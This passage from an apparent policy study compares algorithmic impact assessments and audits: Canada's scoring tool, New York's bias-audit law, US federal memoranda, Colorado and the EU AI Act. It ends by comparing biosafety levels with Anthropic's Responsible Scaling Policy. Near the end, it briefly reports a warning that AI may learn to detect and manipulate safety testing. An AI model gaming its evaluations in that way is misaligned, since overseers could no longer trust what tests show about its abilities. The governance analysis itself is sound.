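Canada put the idea into practice with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019. The directive covers federal systems that make or support official decisions about people, such as whether somebody qualifies for a benefit. It requires the senior official in charge of the programme to complete an algorithmic impact assessment and release the results before the system goes into use. The Secretariat, a central office that sets rules for other departments, oversees compliance.

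The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that produces a score from a department's answers. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. A department completes the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, and publishes the second assessment.

Suppose a department is planning software that recommends whether to approve disability benefits. The last column of the table gives invented scores for this system.

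| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project, including the reasons for automating | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System, including who developed it | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm, including whether its results can be explained | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact on rights, health, income and the environment | 20 | 52 | 28 |
| Data, including personal information | 16 | 55 | 26 |
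| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 90 |

The benefits system's raw score of 90 is 53% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III (high impact). Scores up to 25% are Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III, and above 75% is Level IV (very high).

The department then counts its mitigation points, out of a possible 77. If it has at least 80%, or 62 points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. The benefits system's score falls from 90 to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, which moves the system from Level III to Level II. With 61 points, the department would get no deduction and the system would stay at Level III.

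The level determines the department's other duties. Under the original 2019 directive, systems at Levels I and II could make decisions without direct human involvement, but a person had to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Systems at Level II and above needed review by an outside expert, and Level IV systems also needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. According to the current tool's instructions, the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level. Some duties apply at every level, including taking legal advice, monitoring results and giving people a way to challenge decisions.

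The duties at Level I are light. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gave a machine-learning system used in employment insurance a score of 30, placing it at Level I. The assessment used an older version of the questionnaire. The department did not have to get a peer review or notify people about the system, and the system could make decisions without direct human involvement. The department did have to publish a general explanation of how common decisions were made.

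### What the score adds and what it leaves out

A score is a clearer trigger than NEPA's test of whether an effect is "significant", which officials and judges argue over. Two Canadian departments that give the same answers will have the same duties. The deduction also works like a mitigated finding under NEPA. It gives a department close to a boundary a reason to add safeguards, which is the useful side of what Bradley Karkkainen called a penalty default. Limiting the deduction to 15% prevents the worst abuse, because a system with the highest possible risk score stays at Level IV whatever its department promises.

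Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could consult nobody, collect 62 of the other 67 points and still receive the full deduction. An agency writing a full EIS had to consult.

The rule for missing information is harder to defend. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the option with the lowest score when they don't know the answer to a question. This is sensible for mitigation questions, because it denies credit for unproven safeguards, but it also means that unknown risks are scored as low. If the department in the example didn't know the answers to questions worth six of its 90 points, the system would fall to 84 points and Level II even with no safeguards. The second assessment before launch should correct some of these gaps, but only if somebody has found the answers by then.

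The most serious loss when Canada copied the impact assessment was an outside forum where outsiders could challenge an assessment. The tool's instructions do not provide for public comment on a draft, and outsiders may see only the assessment of the finished system. The instructions mention recourse against the system's decisions, which lets a person who loses a benefit contest that outcome but does not let a campaign group challenge a poor assessment before launch. The Secretariat can press a department to comply, much as the White House budget office can with American privacy assessments, but it is part of the same government as the department.

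The Canadian directive also puts the official who runs the programme in charge of the assessment. Lawyers and privacy staff must be consulted, and higher-risk systems need a peer review, but that official normally remains responsible for the result. The US guidance on privacy assessments at least forbids the person buying a system from reviewing its assessment.

### Missing assessments and later revisions

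Compliance was slow at first. An early article, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, cited a *Globe and Mail* report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. The article also reported criticism that a questionnaire may be a weak way to evaluate a system and that the impact score is open to interpretation.

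In February 2021 the *Globe and Mail* reported that Canada's privacy commissioner said the Department of National Defence had skirted federal rules in its use of AI. Andrew Selbst cited the story as a reason to doubt how often departments completed the assessment when they should.

Departments now publish their assessments on the government's open data portal. The tool's instructions do not include how many have been published or at which levels, and a total would be little help in judging compliance without a count of the systems that should have been assessed. American auditors had the same problem with privacy assessments. A list of all automated systems, which AI Now had proposed as a first step, would let outsiders identify missing assessments.

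The Canadian government has recognised several of the directive's problems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's consultation report, *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, listed peer review, periodic review and the timing of publication among the challenges. The officials responsible call the AIA a work in progress, and the World Privacy Forum (2024) found that they had updated its criteria, requirements and scoring method since 2019.

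The questionnaire now has 21 more questions than in 2024, when the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat listed 51 on risk and 34 on mitigation. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) shows that the responsible official must now complete, approve and publish the assessment; the earlier wording was "completing and releasing". The change makes it harder for an official to blame junior staff for a poor assessment, but it gives nobody outside the programme the power to reject one.

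Departments must also review and update their published assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. For systems developed or bought after April 1, 2020, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* treats a significant modification as a reason for a new assessment. On this point the copy is stronger than the American EIS, which an agency usually does not have to update once it has approved the project.

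### Two aims and two ways to fail

Whether these gaps make an assessment useless depends on its purpose. Four years after his policing proposal, Selbst turned to private companies in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), which distinguishes two aims. One is to make developers think about social effects while the design is still easy to change. The other is to record their decisions and reasons, so that the public and lawmakers can learn from them.

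Corporate routine mainly threatens the first aim of an algorithmic impact assessment, which is to prompt reflection early in a system's design. The assessment depends on the company's cooperation because its engineers know the system best, but the company also wants to make money and avoid lawsuits. A team that sees the assessment as a legal formality may fill it in after settling the design. Selbst therefore expects early reflection to improve systems only in organisations that feel a social obligation to do more than comply.

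The second aim depends less on companies' goodwill. If a hundred companies had to record which data they used to train hiring software and how they tested it, a regulator could compare the records and find out which choices tend to produce discrimination, even if no company changed its product. Selbst thinks this knowledge could make an AIA law worthwhile whatever the companies' motives. At present, lawmakers who want stricter rules have to write them without knowing much about how companies build these systems.

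This argument is persuasive only if the records are accurate and reach somebody outside the company. Snap's assessments of its chatbot raise doubts about both, because they were cursory and the British regulator had to demand them formally. A company that fears lawsuits also has good reason to keep its records vague. So routine can damage the second aim as well, though a regulator can check a document more easily than whether engineers thought hard about a design.

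Canada does better than Europe here because it requires publication, but outsiders learn less from a published score than they would from a written explanation. Selbst lists open-ended questions, early intervention and accountability among the important features of an AIA. Open-ended questions make it harder to compare systems or attach duties to the answers, so a good form probably needs both open-ended and scored questions.

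Selbst's analysis does not apply directly to the Canadian directive, since he says public agencies need a separate discussion. These agencies don't seek profit, but they have deadlines and budgets to meet and reputations to protect. The State Department's thin assessment of the passport chip shows that a public body can also treat an assessment as a formality.

Selbst takes seriously the case for skipping assessments and passing stricter laws immediately. Reformers may get only one chance at legislation, and a weak law could use up the political support for a better one. Some technologies, such as facial recognition, may be dangerous enough to need direct limits now. The case for starting with assessments is strongest where a technology might cause harm, its developers have no incentive to investigate, and the public has no other way to learn about the harm.

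### Testing the forms on students

Much less is known about whether completing an assessment changes anybody's thinking. Johnson and Heidari (2023) investigated this question in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*. In March 2023, 38 students in a university course on AI and society joined an 80-minute video call. They worked in teams of three or four, playing a machine-learning scientist, a product manager and one or two user representatives.

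Each team assessed an imaginary AI product that could hold realistic video conversations. Half of the teams had a version for interviewing job applicants, and the others had a general-purpose version whose users could choose what kind of person to talk to. Each team used one of three forms, from the Canadian government, Microsoft or the US government's Chief Information Officers Council. The students answered the same questions about the product before and after the exercise.

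Half of the students changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, most urgently needed attention. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, and their excitement fell slightly. They also assigned more responsibility to machine-learning experts, and this rise was largest among those who used the Canadian form. Johnson and Heidari suggest this may be because the form covered mitigation in the most detail.

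The wording of the forms clearly influenced which harms the students noticed. Five students who used Microsoft's form named stereotyping as a new concern, and nobody who used the other forms did. Only the American form had a question about children, and several students who used it began to worry about them. A form can therefore make people notice a harm they would have missed, but it can also direct their attention away from harms that its authors left out.

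The students' criticisms matched some of the weaknesses in Canada's design. Several could not understand how the form calculated its scores. One wanted to see which other design choices would have produced a lower score, which amounts to asking for the comparison of alternatives in an EIS. Another complained that many mitigation questions only checked whether an in-house procedure existed, whatever it contained. A department could therefore earn points by writing procedures that nobody follows, which would be symbolic compliance.

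The study is small and provides little evidence about real organisations. Johnson and Heidari did not test whether the changes were statistically significant, and every team completed a form, so an 80-minute discussion without one might have had the same effect. The students had no product to protect, no deadline and no boss waiting for a launch. Selbst expects these pressures to defeat early reflection in companies. The results suggest that a form can prompt reflection in people who are willing to think, but they don't show that it can persuade a reluctant manager to change a design.

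### Harms that nobody foresees

A more basic objection is that an assessment written before an algorithm's launch will be mostly guesswork if nobody can predict the harm. Engineers can study a valley before building a dam, and the dam will stay where they put it. But an algorithm may behave differently when its data changes or when officials start to rely on its advice, and somebody may use it for a purpose its makers never considered.

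Good evidence supports part of this objection. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat itself accepts that the risks of automated decisions are "difficult to fully anticipate" during development. Selbst writes that nobody can yet predict in detail whether a particular AI system will be more or less biased than the people it replaces. In the classroom study, teams with the general-purpose product found that parts of their forms did not fit, because the product's risks depended on how customers would use it.

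But the contrast with dams is exaggerated. Environmental forecasts are uncertain too, as Karkkainen complained, and algorithmic impact assessments inherited this problem, probably in a more severe form. Many algorithmic harms are also familiar by now. A department that automates benefits decisions does not need unusual foresight to ask whether the system will wrongly reject disabled applicants.

Departments can measure some effects instead of forecasting them. Selbst's policing proposal asked departments to run the competing algorithms and measure the results. A department could likewise test its software on old cases and compare error rates for different groups before the software affects anyone. This won't show how officials will behave when they use the software, and old records may contain prejudice, but it replaces some of the guesswork with evidence.

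Tying the assessment to a specific use also helps departments. The Canadian duty arises when a department uses a system to make or support official decisions, so the department can assess a general-purpose chatbot for advising on benefit claims without considering its other possible uses. The company that built the chatbot still has to consider how all its other customers might use it.

The usual reply to the objection is to repeat the assessment. Repetition makes more sense for software than for a dam, because a department can often fix a fault by retraining or reconfiguring the system, while a dam is hard to move. But Reisman and colleagues would let an agency make only minimal updates if little had changed, and Canadian departments choose how often to review their systems. An agency that isn't looking for harm may sincerely report that nothing has changed.

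A second assessment can also miss whatever the first one missed. If the form has no question about children, completing it every two years won't reveal that a system harms them. Somebody has to collect evidence from outside the office that completes the form, through complaints, audits or the independent researchers in AI Now's plan. The Canadian directive requires monitoring of results, but leaves it to the departments themselves.

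Even a good review comes too late for the people the system has already harmed. It may also be hard to act on, because by then the department has trained its staff on the system and may have let the old process lapse. Froomkin saw this difficulty with his expiring notices. He doubted that industry or Congress would tolerate switching off a working system until its owner had produced a proper analysis. He suggested letting the owner either switch it off or pay a penalty that grew with the number of people affected and the time taken to fix the problem.

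## Legal duties to assess or audit algorithms, 2021 to 2026

Between 2021 and 2024, duties to assess algorithms spread beyond Canada's federal departments. New York City required employers to have their hiring software audited for bias. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to assess AI that affects people's rights or safety. Colorado required companies to assess the systems they use for important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. The European Union required the same of public bodies and some companies in Article 27 of its AI Act.

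By late 2026 only the first two duties had ever applied to anyone.

| | New York City's Local Law 144 | OMB memoranda | Colorado's 2024 act | Article 27 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A tool that replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement in hiring or promotion | AI that is a principal basis for a significant decision or action | AI that is a "substantial factor" in an important decision | Use of a high-risk system by a public body, a provider of public services, or certain lenders and insurers |
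| Assessor | An independent auditor whom the employer hires | The agency | The company using the system | The organisation using the system |
| Forum | The city's consumer and worker protection department | The agency's chief AI officer and OMB | The state attorney general | A national regulator |
| Publication | Summary of results on the employer's website | A list of AI uses, without the assessments | None for the assessment | A summary, for public authorities |
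| Penalty | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day | No fine, but the agency must stop using the system | Up to $20,000 per violation | Left to member states |
| Status in late 2026 | In force | Rewritten in 2025 | Repealed before it took effect | Postponed to December 2027 |

### New York's bias audit

New York's City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023 after two delays. An employer that uses software to rank résumés, for example, must hire an independent auditor to test it every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer need not provide one unless another law requires it.

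The idea of a paid, independent auditor comes from finance. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) describe a method modelled partly on financial auditing, which they have used for New York audits. The company tests its own software and the auditor checks the evidence against published criteria, so that auditors do not judge their own tests.

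New York copied finance's rule that auditors must be independent, but much of what supports financial auditors was lost in the transfer. Lam and colleagues point out that algorithm auditors had no agreed procedures or official certification bodies, so two auditors could examine the same tool very differently. Algorithm auditors also depend on fees from the companies they examine, a weakness inherited from financial auditing.

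The New York audit also has no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. A financial auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts meet accounting standards, but the bias auditor only has to report the figures.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. The auditor calculates it by dividing each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group.

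| Group | Screened | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 40 ÷ 40 = 1.00 |
| Women | 150 | 45 | 30% | 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 |

The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

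Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may be discriminatory and deserves investigation. The women's ratio of 0.75 would be below that threshold. Local Law 144 requires the calculation but sets no minimum.

A good ratio doesn't show that the tool is useful, because software that chose applicants by lottery would also score close to 1.00. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that civil rights law calls for a different test, which is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination. The New York ratios also leave out age and disability.

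Averages can also hide discrimination. The city's rules let employers that use the same software pool their data. Suppose a second employer's version selects 80 of 200 men and 75 of 150 women. Together, the two employers select 160 of 400 men and 120 of 300 women, or 40% of each, so the pooled ratio is 1.00. Women who applied to the first employer could not tell from this ratio that it selected 30% of women and 40% of men.

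Auditors may exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because small numbers produce erratic ratios. Employers omitted 20% of the ratios in published audits for this reason, and most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous groups. Employers also don't have to publish ratios for their human recruiters, so an applicant can't tell whether avoiding the software would help.

### Why a missing audit may be legal

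Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether job seekers could find the audits and notices. They listed employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, then added leading internship providers and employers whose audits they had found in an earlier search. They removed employers far from New York and randomly sampled 391 of the rest.

In October and November 2023, 155 students searched these employers' websites and job listings, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

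| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The sample isn't typical of the whole job market, since employers that recruit at Cornell mostly offer professional jobs. Including employers already known to have posted audits probably raised the rate, but the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

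These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer with no recorded audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may have posted an audit that the students missed. Other employers may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are breaking the law.

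The main cause is that the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Suppose two employers buy the same résumé-ranking software. The one that treats the ranking as the most important factor needs an audit, but the one that tells its recruiters to weigh the ranking and the interview equally does not. Neither has to publish its reasoning, and applicants have no formal way to challenge it.

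Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, says in *New York City AI Law* that an earlier draft covered most hiring tools.

In finance, outsiders can more easily tell when a company needs an audit. Anyone can see that a company's shares trade on a stock exchange, and therefore that it owes investors audited accounts. New York's audit requirement, by contrast, depends on how recruiters use a score in private. A company can similarly avoid consulting a European data protection regulator by rating its own risk as medium, but a New York employer can avoid the audit altogether.

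Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. A poor published ratio could help the EEOC or a rejected applicant to sue, and a discrimination case may cost far more than the city's fines, which Wright and colleagues calculate at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Selective publication would explain the difference, although the researchers could not prove it.

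Burrows describes how the Trump administration is attacking the law on disparate impact, which prohibits some practices that disadvantage a group even when nobody intends to discriminate. Weaker federal enforcement might make employers less afraid to publish their ratios. It would also give them less reason to replace a biased tool, because New York relied on other laws to address any bias its audits revealed.

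Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however the employer claims to use it. They also want employers to file audits in one public collection, which would make existing audits easier to find. In September 2023 Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, reported finding five companies' results, although the Cornell team had located audits from 14 employers about a month earlier.

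### The comptroller's audit of enforcement

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective".

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). Better telephone staff would solve only part of this problem, because applicants can't complain about software they don't know exists.

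The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some concerning auditors' independence and data. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help.

All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so even a perfect review of them would have missed every employer that had published nothing.

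Wright and colleagues wrote that Local Law 144 did not let the department investigate without a complaint, but the comptroller concluded that it could. The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full. It refused to research why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without them, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence that violations were widespread. But the department is unlikely to find such evidence if it waits for complaints from people who can't see the violations.

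Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official. Algorithmic decisions are among his early priorities. Levine could also propose a broader definition of "substantially assist", because the current one is in the department's own rules.

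### Federal agencies and their own deadlines

A 2020 executive order required US agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that 20 of 23 agencies had listed a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five agencies had given complete information about each use.

OMB's memorandum M-24-10, issued in March 2024, required agencies to write an impact assessment for each of their most sensitive uses of AI, test the system in realistic conditions and have it reviewed by someone who had not helped to develop it. If a system affected people's rights, the agency also had to look for discrimination and consult the groups affected. OMB told agencies not to use AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks, a limit that the National Environmental Policy Act does not impose.

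The inventories published in December 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses, 227 of which the agencies themselves classified as affecting rights or safety. The safeguards applied where AI was a "principal basis" for a decision or action, so an agency could argue that they did not cover software that only advised a caseworker. Employers can avoid New York's rules with much the same argument, though the inventories at least give outsiders a list of systems to ask about.

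Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to adopt the safeguards or stop using the system. They could ask OMB for an extension of up to one year. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard if it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work, but had to report the waiver to OMB. That officer was responsible for both promoting and controlling AI, a conflict of interest much like the one in federal privacy assessments.

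In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21. The new memorandum kept the impact assessment, the internal review and the waivers for "high-impact" AI. It dropped the separate duties to test for discrimination and to offer people a way to opt out where practicable. It also gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to put the remaining safeguards in place. For an agency with a full extension under the old memorandum, the December 2025 deadline therefore never took effect.

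Neither memorandum created an outside forum. OMB can press an agency to comply, but it is part of the same executive branch and its priorities change with the president.

### Colorado's repeal and Europe's delay

Colorado's 2024 act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to write an annual impact assessment for each high-risk system, which the attorney general could have demanded to see. But the act would have presumed that a company that followed the required procedures had taken reasonable care, unless the attorney general showed otherwise. This presumption wrote into statute a version of the judicial deference that Edelman found in employment law.

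Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it. They postponed its effective date from February to June 2026, and the act faced industry criticism and a federal legal challenge. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) reports that it will take effect on January 1, 2027. The new law does not impose a duty of care or require impact assessments.

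Colorado replaced one borrowed instrument with another. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares the new law to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which requires a lender that rejects someone because of a credit report to tell them so. According to CFO Dive, a Colorado employer whose software "materially influences" a rejection will have to explain the software's role within 30 days.

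A notice reaches the person with the strongest reason to object, and a rejection is easier to identify than a "high-risk" system. But the notice arrives after the harm, and one rejected applicant can't see whether the software rejects women more often than men, which an assessment of the whole system could have shown. The company must also still judge whether its software "materially influenced" the decision.

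The EU has kept its fundamental rights impact assessment, but nobody has to write one yet. Under Article 27, a welfare office that wants to use a high-risk system to assess benefit claims must describe how and how often it will use the system, who may be affected and what harm they may suffer. It must also explain how staff will supervise the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The office can build on an existing data protection impact assessment, and must send the results to a national regulator before first using the system.

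The European Parliament had wanted this duty to cover a much wider range of organisations. In the final version, most private employers are exempt even if they use high-risk hiring software. The duty also does not apply if a developer decides that a system on the Act's high-risk list poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The developer must document this judgement, which gives a regulator more to check than New York's law does.

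Enforcement of Article 27 is uncertain because the 2024 text did not include it among the duties that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and left the penalty to each member state.

The EU postponed the duty in July 2026, saying that the necessary standards and support had to be ready first. For this group of high-risk systems, the duty now starts on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless somebody substantially modifies them, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A developer therefore has a reason to release a product before the deadline and change it as little as possible afterwards. According to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the amendments also give organisations "greater allowances" in their Article 27 assessments.

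### Whether weak duties lead to stronger ones

Wright and colleagues criticize New York's law but defend it as a first step. An employer that has to commission an audit must find out which tools it uses, measure their results and discuss whether it needs them. Auditors gain experience, and legislators can learn from the law's mistakes. On this view, auditing standards develop in response to the demand that such a law creates, so waiting for perfect standards would prevent them from developing.

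Some evidence supports this. By August 2023, five software vendors had posted audits although the law did not apply to them. Training courses for algorithm auditors have begun to appear. One employer told the Cornell researchers that it had stopped using AI hiring tools for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes other employers pulling back too. But none of this shows that hiring became fairer, because the recruiters who replace the software may be more biased than it was.

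Later laws give the argument only limited support. Connecticut drew on New York's law for rules that take effect in October 2027 but left out the compulsory bias audit. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that courts there may consider an employer's bias testing when judging discrimination claims, so auditors could find work without a mandate. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment, also without requiring an audit.

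Judging by the older instruments, a weak duty is likely to improve when it is enforced. Agencies took environmental impact statements seriously once judges began stopping projects. Courts rarely enforced federal privacy assessments, and after two decades these often still came too late. Whether New York's audits improve may also depend on whether the city starts investigating employers that have posted nothing.

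## Biosafety levels and company safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for models that might one day act dangerously on their own or help somebody build a biological weapon. It was the first frontier safety framework, a policy that ties safeguards to the dangerous capabilities of a company's most advanced models. By March 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic modelled its policy loosely on biosafety levels, which US laboratories use to decide how to contain dangerous germs.

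### The four biosafety levels

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and National Institutes of Health (NIH) set out the biosafety levels in a 1984 manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*. Each level combines working practices, equipment and building design, and adds to the level below.

| Level | Typical agent | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Handwashing and basic good practice at an open bench |
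| 2 | *Salmonella*, hepatitis B virus | Restricted access, and a ventilated cabinet for work that could create spray |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | Two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inward, and cabinets for all open work |
| 4 | Ebola virus | An isolated zone, a full-body suit with its own air supply or a sealed cabinet, and filtered exhaust |

A laboratory choosing a level starts with the agent, which is the germ or toxin it plans to handle. NIH sorts known agents into four risk groups according to how severe a disease they cause and whether doctors can prevent or treat it. The risk group suggests a level but doesn't settle it, because the danger also depends on the work. For example, staff can test blood containing HIV at level 2, but the manual recommends level 3 for producing the virus in industrial quantities.

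When scientists know little about an agent, they start with stricter precautions. In early 2020 the CDC recommended level 3 for growing the new coronavirus, although laboratories could run routine tests on patients' samples at level 2.

Biosafety officers know from decades of infections in hospitals and laboratories how common agents spread and how often they kill. Engineers can also test the containment itself, for instance by checking every year that air flows into a level 3 room and not out of it.

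### Committees, funding and inspectors

The manual is advisory, but other rules give it force. An institution that takes NIH money for research on altered genetic material must follow NIH's guidelines in all such research, even when someone else funds it. It must have an institutional biosafety committee of at least five people, including at least two outsiders who represent the surrounding community. Scientists need the committee's approval before starting many of the riskier experiments, and NIH can suspend or end funding if the institution breaks the rules.

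A stricter law covers select agents, which are pathogens and toxins on a federal list because they could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. Anyone who holds one, including a private company, must register with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture, whose inspectors visit the laboratory.

Regulators used these powers against Texas A&M University. In 2006 a worker there caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, from a select agent, and the university did not report the infection as the law required. After a campaign group obtained the records in 2007, the CDC suspended all of the university's work on select agents. The university later agreed to pay $1 million.

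### Accidents and gaps in biosafety

In 2014 staff at one of the CDC's level 3 laboratories failed to kill a batch of anthrax bacteria before passing samples to colleagues in less secure rooms, potentially exposing dozens of people. The next year the Defense Department discovered that staff at an Army laboratory in Utah had sent live anthrax, which they believed was dead, to almost 200 laboratories over more than a decade. Walls and filters could not help in either case, because staff sent the bacteria out themselves after trusting a procedure that didn't work.

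Oversight also had gaps. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that no federal agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had. In 2017 it found that the select agent inspectors were not fully independent, because the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run some of the laboratories they regulate.

Federal inspectors may never visit a private laboratory that takes no federal money and holds no select agents. In December 2022 a local official in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose attached to a supposedly empty warehouse. The building housed an unlicensed laboratory with containers labelled as HIV, malaria and other infectious agents.

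### What Anthropic copied in 2023

Anthropic's first policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Level 1 covered systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, and level 2 covered the chatbots of 2023, including Anthropic's Claude. Level 3 was for models that made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than a search engine or textbook would, or that showed a limited ability to act on their own. Anthropic did not define level 4 but promised to do so before it trained a level 3 model.

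Each level had its own safeguards. For level 3, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, from theft. The company also had to show through testing that users could not easily get dangerous help from the model.

Anthropic would test for level 3 abilities at least every three months and whenever a model's effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently the developer uses it. The tests had to leave a sixfold margin so that Anthropic would have warning well before a model became dangerous. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would pause.

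| Feature | Biosafety levels | Anthropic's 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Four, all defined | Three defined, with more to follow |
| Knowledge of the hazard | A catalogue of known agents | Tests of each new model |
| Containment | Rooms, filters and cabinets that engineers can test | Computer security, and limits on what the model will do for users |
| Outside reviewers | At least two outsiders on the committee that approves riskier experiments | None with power to refuse |
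| Enforcement | Funding conditions, and inspections for select agents | Anthropic's own staff and board |
| Stopping work | The committee, NIH or inspectors can stop it | Anthropic promises to pause |

The hardest difference to overcome is that AI has no equivalent of the catalogue of known pathogens. A laboratory that orders Ebola virus knows what it will receive, but an AI developer learns what a model can do only by training and testing it. Even then the tests may miss something, and they face a problem that does not arise with bacteria. Anthropic warns in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

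Containment also has a different purpose. A laboratory never intends anyone outside to have its Ebola virus, whereas Anthropic sells access to its models. Protecting the weights is like locking the laboratory door, but Anthropic also has to stop millions of customers from misusing its product, and biosafety offers little guidance on that.

Anthropic's promise to pause adapted a laboratory rule that is almost a physical constraint. Scientists without a level 4 facility can't safely work on Ebola virus, and a committee or funder can stop them if they try. Anthropic had no outside body to apply its version of the rule. Its board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect board members, but neither could do the job of a committee that includes independent scientists and local residents.

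In Dolowitz and Marsh's terms, this was an incomplete transfer, because Anthropic left out the institutions that made biosafety levels binding. One company could not create federal inspectors, but it could have given an outside committee the right to block a training run or a release.

### From levels to arguments, 2024 and 2025

In October 2024, the second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy redefined levels such as ASL-3 as sets of safeguards, and models no longer had levels of their own. Separate capability thresholds determined when a model needed stronger safeguards, so a model could cross the threshold for biological weapons without crossing the one for AI research.

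The second version also replaced preset tests with an affirmative case. Previously, a model could stay at its level if it failed certain dangerous tasks. Now staff had to argue from all the evidence that the model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic borrowed this approach partly from the safety cases used in hazardous industries. It said that preset tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the best tests changed too quickly for the board to approve them in advance.

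An affirmative case can include evidence that a fixed test would leave out. But outsiders can check a fixed test more easily, and it leaves less room for interpretation by a company that both writes and judges its own case.

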